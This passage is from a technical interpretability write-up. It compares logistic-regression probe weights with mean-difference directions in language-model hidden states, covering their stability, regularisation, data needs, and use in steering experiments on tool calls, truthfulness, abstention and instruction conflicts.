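The gap between a probe's weights and the mean difference can be entirely systematic, meaning it would remain with unlimited data. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a sketch of hypothetical data. They assume that a model represents a statement's truth along one direction and another feature along a second, non-perpendicular direction. The second feature varies independently of truth.

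Suppose truth moves the hidden state by (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and a second feature moves it by (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8). True statements then sit at (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and false ones at (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). The mean difference is (2, 0), which lies along the truth direction. The maximum-margin boundary has weights of (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the second feature and 37 degrees from the truth direction. These weights give both true statements a score of 0.8 and both false ones −0.8, so the second feature doesn't affect the score.

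Copying these four points a thousand times would change neither direction. Any random half that contains all four would give the same maximum-margin weights, so the weights' split-half cosine would be 1. The weights and the mean difference can therefore each reproduce perfectly across splits and still point in different directions. In the earlier example with two halves, by contrast, the ideal weights and the mean difference both point along (1, 0), and the estimated weights differ between halves only because of sampling error.

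Based on their sketch, Marks and Tegmark take the mean difference as the candidate truth direction. They use the covariance only to place the decision boundary, and only when the test data come from the same source as the training data. A researcher can then keep the filter's accuracy without treating the filter as the direction of the concept.

The mean difference has a weakness too, because it depends on how often each kind of statement occurs. In the same geometry, suppose the second feature is positive in three quarters of the true statements and one quarter of the false ones. The mean difference becomes (2.6, 0.8), which is 17 degrees from the truth direction. The maximum-margin weights stay at (0.8, −0.6), because all four kinds of statement still occur and their frequencies don't affect the boundary. The mean difference can therefore agree between two halves of one dataset but shift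 in another dataset with a different mix of requests.

Both causes lower the cosine between weights and mean difference, so a single cosine can't separate them. A rough calculation from Mehrafarin and Konstas's results suggests that sampling error is not the whole explanation. For Llama, the previous section's overlap correction gave estimated cosines between two separate datasets of about 0.28 for weights and 0.96 for mean differences. If the weights and the mean difference had the same true direction and independent errors, the expected cosine between them would be √(0.28 × 0.96), or about 0.52, but the measured value was 0.30. For Qwen, the expected value is 0.59 and the measured value is 0.23.

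The correction is unreliable for probe weights, but its known biases probably raise the corrected cosine rather than lower it. It uses the least similar pair of folds, which makes the weights look less stable than they typically are and so makes the correction too large. The weights and the mean difference also come from the same training states, so their errors probably raise the measured cosine. A cleaner test would estimate the weights on one half of the questions and the mean difference on the other, then compare the cosine between them with the two split-half cosines.

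### The penalty as a dial

The regularised formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ multiplies the mean difference along each principal direction by 1/(e + λ), where e is the variance in that direction, so no component is multiplied by more than 1/λ. When λ is small, the result is close to the best classifier for the estimated covariance. When λ is much larger than every variance, all components are multiplied by nearly the same number, so the result points almost along Δμ.

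Adding λ to the diagonal has the same effect on the covariance as adding independent noise with variance λ to every coordinate. *Learning how to explain neural networks* mentions this link between noise and penalties. A probe trained on noisy hidden states can't rely on tiny differences along a direction where the states vary little, because the noise would hide them.

The table applies the formula to the example with variances of 1 and 0.01. The two halves have the same weights except for the sign of the second weight.

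| λ | Weights in the two halves | Cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, ±2) | −0.60 | 0.756 |
| 0.01 | (0.99, ±1) | −0.01 | 0.759 |
| 0.1 | (0.91, ±0.18) | 0.92 | 0.760 |
| 1 | (0.50, ±0.02) | 0.997 | 0.760 |
| Mean difference | (1, ±0.02) | 0.999 | 0.760 |

The cosine varies over almost its whole range while the AUROC changes by 0.004. A researcher who chooses the penalty by AUROC alone would see little difference between the first row and the last.

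The penalty doesn't reduce accuracy here because the ideal weight on the second coordinate is zero. When a probe needs to cancel noise, a heavy penalty makes it less accurate. Sadeghi and Becker measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, using hidden states at the end of true and false answers and of positive and negative reviews. These labels describe the text, not a choice by the model. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ, expressed as multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate. The best direction, near λ = τ, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in every combination of model and label, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The cosine between the directions at the two ends of the λ range was 0.25 to 0.46.

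At λ = τ, even a direction with no variance is magnified only twice as much as one with average variance. Moderate regularisation thus gave the best predictions and also greatly limited the magnification that makes weights unstable. But the results cover only accuracy along the family, so how well the direction at λ = τ would reproduce is unknown. λ also needs a common scale across models, because average variances were about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A λ of 1 would regularise very heavily in Llama and have almost no effect in Gemma.

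*Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) shows that these regularised directions trace a path between the classical discriminant and the mean difference. Fel and colleagues extend the path beyond the mean difference. For each direction, they multiply the squared correlation between its score and the label by the score's variance raised to a power γ. With γ = 0, the direction that maximises this product is the best linear classifier. With γ = 1 it is the mean difference, and as γ grows it approaches the direction of greatest variance, regardless of the labels. The mean difference is therefore weighted towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, while the classifier depends only on how well the score predicts the label.

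### A heavy penalty after rescaling

The usual rescaling of each coordinate to a standard deviation of one changes the direction that the weights of a logistic regression approach as the penalty grows. A larger penalty shrinks the weights, and the predicted probabilities approach one half if the classes are the same size. Every example then has an error of about one half in size, so the formula for αw gives all examples the same influence. The weights therefore point along the mean difference of the rescaled states, which is Δμ/σ in each coordinate, where σ is that coordinate's original standard deviation. Converting the weights to the original coordinates divides by σ again, so the final direction is Δμ/σ².

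With standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 and a mean difference of (1, 0.1), a very heavy penalty gives converted weights of (1, 10), whose cosine with the mean difference is only 0.20. The weights in the worked example would not become stable either, because the regularised formula gives converted weights for the two halves with a cosine between −0.60 and −0.72 whatever the penalty. Rescaling gives both coordinates the same spread, so the penalty does not shrink the quiet coordinate's weight first, and the conversion then magnifies the error in that weight.

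Rescaling doesn't remove correlations, so a penalty still helps with correlated coordinates. For the two coordinates with a correlation of 0.99, a λ of 0.1 limits the magnification along the quiet diagonal to a factor of 10 instead of 100. A stronger penalty would probably have helped the probe weights of Said and colleagues less than it would have without rescaling. To make a heavy penalty lead to the mean difference, a researcher can divide all coordinates by the same number.

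### How much data the mean difference needs

The mean difference avoids the division by variances, but it still contains sampling error. The error in each coordinate has an expected square of σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of calls and non-calls in one half. Summed over all coordinates, this is tr Σ · (1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where tr Σ is the total within-class variance. The previous section's formula for the expected split-half cosine, S/(S + E), then becomes:

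‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + tr Σ · (1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

Suppose ‖Δμ‖² is 16 and tr Σ is 400. With 50 examples per class in each half, the error term is 400 × 0.04 = 16 and the expected cosine is 0.5. With 200 per class, the error term is 4 and the cosine is 0.8. Reaching 0.9 would take 450 per class in each half, or 1,800 requests in total.

The size of the rarer class limits the expected cosine. If each half has 20 calls and 180 non-calls, the expected cosine is 0.42, compared with 0.67 for 100 of each. Repeated runs of the same request don't add to these counts.

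Reducing the variance can help as much as adding data. Suppose three quarters of the within-class variance comes from the topic of the request, and the researcher collects 50 pairs of requests per half. Each pair has a call and a non-call on the same topic, so subtracting one state from the other within each pair removes the variance due to topic. The error term falls from 16 to 4, and the expected cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same gain as from four times as many unpaired requests.

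A mean difference can also predict well when there are too few examples to make its direction stable. Suppose the total variance of 400 is spread evenly over 2,048 coordinates. With 50 examples per class, the estimated mean difference is about 45 degrees from the true one, yet the classes are more than 6 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, and the AUROC is almost 1. The errors are spread over so many directions that they add little noise to any single score. This may partly explain why AfroLlama's English sentiment directions agreed poorly in the previous section even though a probe classified the messages well.

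### When the weights would be the steadier direction

Either the mean difference or the probe weights can be more stable, depending on the directions in which the classes differ. If the researcher knows Σ, the expected split-half cosine of the weights has the same form as that of the mean difference, with Σ⁻¹Δμ in place of Δμ and tr Σ⁻¹ in place of tr Σ. The noise in the mean difference therefore comes mainly from the directions with the most variance, while the noise in the weights comes mainly from those with the least.

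The weights can also be more stable than the mean difference, as a reversed version of the first example shows. The variances are still 1 and 0.01, but the classes now differ only on the low-variance coordinate, with Δμ = (0, 0.1). The best possible AUROC is still 0.760. If the estimates from the two halves are off by one standard error in opposite directions on the high-variance coordinate, the mean differences are (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1), with a cosine of −0.6. The weights are (0.2, 10) and (−0.2, 10), with a cosine of 0.999. The mean difference from the first half has an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.756 for the weights from that half.

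Two things make this reversal less likely for real hidden states. First, the researcher has to estimate Σ, often from fewer examples than there are coordinates, which adds error to the weights but not to the mean difference. Second, the classes may differ along high-variance directions. When Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states from two Llama 2 models along the two directions of greatest variance, true and false statements separated clearly, but they had built those datasets so that little besides truth varied. In a varied set of tool requests, topic and wording could account for most of the variance, and calls and non-calls might differ along directions with much less variance.

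## Testing whether the direction changes the choice

Probe weights and mean differences can point in very different directions, so a researcher has to steer with each one to test whether it affects the model's choice.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

The most common intervention adds a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. For the weather assistant, a researcher would use a positive α on requests the model answered directly, to see whether it now calls the service. They would use a negative α on requests that led to a call. If v is the mean difference at its original length, α = 1 moves the average non-call state onto the average call state, and α = 10 moves it ten times as far.

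Projecting a direction out removes the hidden state's component along it. With v̂ for v scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

Projecting out v̂ sets every request's component along it to zero, so later layers can't use differences between requests along this direction. This tests whether the model's choice depends on that component, while adding the direction tests whether a push along it can change the choice.

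Zero may itself be an unusual value. Suppose the component along v̂ averages 10 for calls and 8 for non-calls. Projecting it out moves the states by 8 to 10 units, although the classes differ by only 2. Setting the component to 9 for every request removes the same information with a much smaller change. Balp-Straffon and colleagues use a formula that sets the component to any target T:

h′ = h + (T − v̂·h)v̂

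With T = 0, this is the same as projecting the direction out.

If removing the component along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's choices, the model doesn't need that component at that layer and position. It may still use the same information, because other directions can also carry it and later layers can retrieve it from earlier tokens. The main steering experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues, Cox and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker all add directions, so they test whether a direction can influence the choice, not whether the model needs it.

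### Controls for size and damage

A researcher should test steering on requests that weren't used to compute the direction, because the direction can pick up details specific to the requests that were. The researcher should also check the steering program. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) confirmed that adding a direction at zero strength reproduced the unmodified text exactly, and that the effect grew with the strength.

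Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the change alone. The mean difference for an unrelated concept is often a stricter comparison, because hidden states vary along it in normal use but hardly vary along most random directions.

Projecting out a random direction is a poor control. In 2,048 dimensions, it removes on average only 1/2,048 of the state's squared length, so it would have almost no effect even on a fragile model. A fairer control moves the state along the random direction by the same distance that removing the probe's direction moved it.

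The researcher also has to read or at least filter the outputs, because broken text can pass an automatic check. In one setting that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried, their program counted 27.6 per cent of outputs as following the system message, but 98.3 per cent of all outputs were repetition loops.

### Steering tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues predict tool calls with logistic regression but steer with the mean difference, computed just before the reasoning starts. Their steering results therefore don't test the probe's weights. They steered 100 held-out examples for each model, benchmark and direction of change. The table gives the percentage of choices that steering changed when the models reasoned before acting. The three steering strengths are α = 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they are 10, 20 and 30.

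| Model and benchmark | Change | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Calls suppressed | 10 | 26 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Calls induced | 16 | 38 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Calls suppressed | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Calls induced | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Calls suppressed | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Calls induced | 3 | 13 | 21 |
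| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Calls suppressed | 9 | 27 | 58 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Calls induced | 29 | 52 | 79 |

The effect clearly grows with the strength in seven of the eight rows. The exception is suppression in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, where tripling the strength made no visible difference. Each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. In one place the study reports 45 suppressed calls instead of 49, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

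As a control, the team steered with a true/false direction from ProntoQA, a set of logic questions. This changed no choices in any model or benchmark, which makes it unlikely that the flips in the table come from random variation between runs. However, the team tested only one control direction, and adding random directions would have been useful. They also matched the control by the size of the activations it came from, so the two vectors may have had different lengths.

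The size of the strongest pushes is hard to judge. In the team's formula, the mean difference keeps its original length, so α = 12 would move a state twelve times the average distance between the classes. But the team used larger multipliers for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL because the hidden states there are much longer. An unscaled mean difference would probably be longer too, reducing the need for larger multipliers, so the team may have rescaled it.

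The team added the vector while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reasoning and answer. The flips therefore show that the direction can influence the choice, but not that it does so before the reasoning starts. Qwen3-4B was harder to steer without reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest steering suppressed 18 per cent of calls and induced 29 per cent without reasoning, compared with 49 and 62 per cent with reasoning. This suggests that part of the effect builds up in the reasoning text. Adding the vector only at the last prompt token would test the early state more directly.

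The steered text stayed readable, but its reasoning was often poor. In the "Baby Shark" example, the steered model called the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the steered responses differed from the originals. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on 58 of the induced calls, and in 53 of these the steered model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call.

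### When random pushes also change answers

Cox and colleagues steer with the same mean difference they use as a probe, so they don't compare it with logistic regression weights. On yes-or-no questions the model originally answered correctly, they push it towards the opposite answer, varying the steering strength α from 0 to 20. At α = 0 there is no steering, so those runs show how often sampling alone changes an answer.

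For each comparison example, they drew a new random direction, perpendicular to the mean difference and of the same length. These random pushes changed many answers too. As the strength grew, the flip rate generally levelled off near 50 per cent, as it would if the model were choosing answers at random. The mean difference still flipped more answers than the random directions in every combination of the five models and four tasks. The gap was widest in the two largest models, because random pushes affected them less.

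A flip rate of 40 per cent is therefore weak evidence in a yes-or-no task if the push was strong enough to make the model answer at random. Reversing the sign of α gives a clearer test. If the direction influences the answer, "yes" becomes more common with one sign and less common with the other, whereas a model answering at random says "yes" about half the time with either sign.

Strong pushes also produced more outputs without a readable answer, which the flip rates exclude. The readable outputs had problems too. Cox and colleagues used a judge model to classify a random sample of 200 steered responses with wrong answers. It put 108 in the worst category, with a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. In another 47, the steered model invented a premise that supported the new answer. Cox and colleagues reasonably take such cases as a sign of intact reasoning, but these cases are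 a minority of the sample.

In another 40 responses, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The push seems to have changed the answer in these responses without changing the reasoning. But Cox and colleagues applied the push to every token after the prompt, including the answer, and they acknowledge that it may just have made one answer token more likely. They suggest stopping the push before the final answer to separate these effects.

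In GPT-OSS-20B, steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions, even for anachronisms, where the early state predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. A direction can therefore predict a choice well even when this kind of steering along it barely changes the choice.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so equal length doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared directions at the same side effect, meaning the same average change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

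KL = Σ p·ln(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability without the push, q is its probability with the push, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the push changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.020.

They steered with the family of regularised directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference. In all three models, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that predicted best was. For truthfulness, they measured the effect as the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. The best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect, and no direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference.

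Results for sentiment were more mixed. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better. When Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

Their experiment on abstention tests something closer to a decision. They asked 4,000 trivia questions and allowed the models to answer "I don't know". They took the mean difference between questions for which none of six answers was correct and questions for which at least one was. The model abstained on most of the first group, so the direction mainly separates declining from answering correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each push added to the abstention rate on questions where the model's wrong answer varied between samples.

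| Model | Mean difference | Best probe | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 32 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 28 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The mean difference was clearly better than the probe only in Llama, but both had a much larger effect than a random direction. On questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the mean difference raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points. Stronger pushes along random directions also affected uncertain answers far more than confident ones, so a control should use the same requests as the real intervention. Otherwise, a difference in the model's confidence could be mistaken for a difference between directions.

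This comparison is a good reason not to assume that the best predictor is also the best steering direction, but it has two limitations. The "probes" come from a formula rather than logistic regression, and directions with equal side effects on neutral text may still disrupt the model's answers to the questions by different amounts.

### Steering with averaged probe weights

Probe weights can also steer a model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of their instruction conflicts, including JSON against plain English. They trained a logistic regression for each conflict and averaged the four weight vectors. Adding this average at layer 12 raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system message from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. At a somewhat lower strength, the average reached 39.5 per cent, while the four separate vectors reached 11 to 26 per cent.

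The team's covariance-adjusted mean difference separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but steering with it reached only 15.6 per cent and caused refusals and repetition. The covariance adjustment may explain these problems, because the team added only 0.000001 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, about one ten-thousandth of the average variance Sadeghi and Becker measured in a middle layer of the same model. With so little regularisation, the vector can contain large components along directions in which hidden states hardly vary.

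The team's three types of probe also point in very different directions. In Llama, the absolute cosine at the last prompt token, averaged over layers, was 0.022 between the plain and adjusted mean differences, 0.069 between the plain mean difference and the logistic regression, and 0.296 between the adjusted mean difference and the logistic regression. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. The three pairs ranked in the same order in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Without split-half cosines, it isn't clear how much of the disagreement is sampling error.

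The team did not steer with the plain mean difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaged probe weights work better than it does. Averaging may have helped because it cancels errors and features specific to one conflict. A single probe trained on all conflicts steered less well, which the team attributes to the conflicts with the largest differences dominating its weights.

The averaged vector's effect is more certain than what it represents. When the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, 85 per cent of the steered responses followed the system message. When the two instructions were swapped, almost none did. A vector that meant "follow the system message" should have worked in both arrangements, whereas one that favoured plain English would produce this pattern. Steering also worked in only one arrangement of the tense conflict. In that test, the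 team found that the automatic check wrongly counted any response without past-tense verbs as present tense, so it accepted a steered response in the future tense.

### Predicting success without producing it

Steering has been least successful when the probe predicts whether an answer is correct instead of which choice the model will make. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model could abandon a line of calculation and return to an earlier one. Near the end of its reasoning, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct.

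The team steered the model with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. On 256 held-out puzzles, steering with the mean difference corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, and steering with the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering with probe weights across all 22 attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention blocks) corrected 3 and spoiled 7. These results could easily be due to chance. If each changed answer were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time.

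Some of these directions, especially the mean differences at attention heads, were quite stable from one point in the reasoning to the next. This is different from being stable between two samples of puzzles, but it didn't make steering work either. The pushes did change the length of the reasoning and how often the model backtracked, so they weren't too weak to have an effect.

Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same layers four times for each token. They included probe weights, a mean difference, the gradient of a probe's score and three small trained adapters. None consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions. One adapter raised its reward during training but did no better on 12 held-out tasks than a random direction of the same size. Tests this small could have missed a modest benefit. The steering directions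 also came from earlier probes, not the ones that made the study's best early predictions.

Pushing the model along a probe's direction may be more likely to fail for correctness than for tool calls, because the correct action differs from question to question. Calling a tool is roughly the same action every time, so a single push could plausibly favour it. But the correct step might be "multiply 10 by 50" in one puzzle and "add 6 and 75" in another, and the same push can't favour the right step in each.

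Mehrafarin and Konstas show how much the question matters. They built a separate direction for each question from hidden states in the model's chain of thought for that question. They took the mean of the states that had produced the right answer when patched in, and subtracted half the mean of the states that had not. Before the model answered, they rotated the last prompt state to point along this direction without changing its length.

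On Llama 3.1 8B, this rotation raised average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent, above the 69 per cent the model achieved with its full chain of thought. Rotating towards the mean of the failed states lowered accuracy to 9 per cent. Rotating every question towards its task's average direction left accuracy at 46 per cent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the question-specific directions raised accuracy from 52 to 86 per cent, but the task averages gave 50 per cent.

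Building each direction requires the correct answer to the question it is tested on, so the 85 per cent is not a held-out result, and the direction may carry part of that answer. The result does show that a suitable hidden state exists for most questions, but it does not provide a way to find that state for a new question. The failure of the task average is limited evidence against ordinary steering, because the full rotation replaces the state's original direction instead of adding to it.

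### What stability implies about the effect of a push

A small push αv changes the difference between the logits for calling and not calling by approximately α(g·v), where the vector g describes how strongly later layers respond to movement in each direction. Neither the split-half cosine nor the AUROC measures g.

In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01, the two halves gave weights of (1, ±2) and mean differences of (1, ±0.02). Suppose later layers depend only on the first coordinate, so g = (1, 0). A push of length 1 along either mean difference changes the logit difference by 1.00, while the same push along either set of weights changes it by 0.45. The two sets of weights point in very different directions, but pushing along either one has exactly the same effect on the choice.

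To match the mean difference's effect, the researcher would have to add the full vector (1, 2). This moves the second coordinate by 2, or 20 of its standard deviations. In a real model, a shift this large could easily damage the model's text before it changed the choice.

Now suppose later layers respond only to the second coordinate. The stable mean difference then has almost no effect, while the unstable weights have effects of 0.89 and −0.89. A researcher with the first half of the data would conclude that the direction induces calls, and one with the second half that it suppresses them.

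A steering result is therefore more likely to recur with new data if the direction is stable, but the result may be that steering has no effect. An unstable direction may still change the choice, as Braun's experiments also suggest. A researcher can test whether the result recurs by steering the same held-out requests with the direction from each half of the data and comparing the changes request by request.

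### Why successful steering does not show normal use

A push can change a choice through a component that plays no part in the model's normal choices. Suppose the model calls the weather service more often when a request sounds urgent, but no request in the data sounds urgent. Pushing along an urgency direction would make it call more often, even though urgency explains none of the calls it made in the data.

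Keeping the push within the normal range makes this less likely. A researcher can take the hidden state from a request that led to a direct answer and replace its component along v̂ with the component from a similar request that led to a call. In the formula with target T, this means setting T to the second request's component. If the choice often changes, a difference of natural size along v̂ is enough to affect it.

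Even this test can mislead when v̂ mixes two kinds of component. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for calls and −1 for non-calls, but later layers don't use it. The second coordinate is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. The model's choice normally depends on something else. With v̂ = (1, 1)/√2, replacing a non-call's component along v̂ with a call's moves its state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This gives the second coordinate a value it never normally takes, which could trigger a call. Projecting v̂ out would also change the second coordinate, so that test could wrongly suggest that the model uses the direction too.

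Probe weights can easily contain such a mixture, for example when they include suppressor variables. The mean difference here is (2, 0), and swapping the component along it would correctly have no effect. But a mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. If requests that lead to calls are also shorter and more likely to name a city, the vector includes length and city names, and any of these could cause the effect. Computing the mean difference from requests matched on length and city names would narrow down the explanation before any steering.
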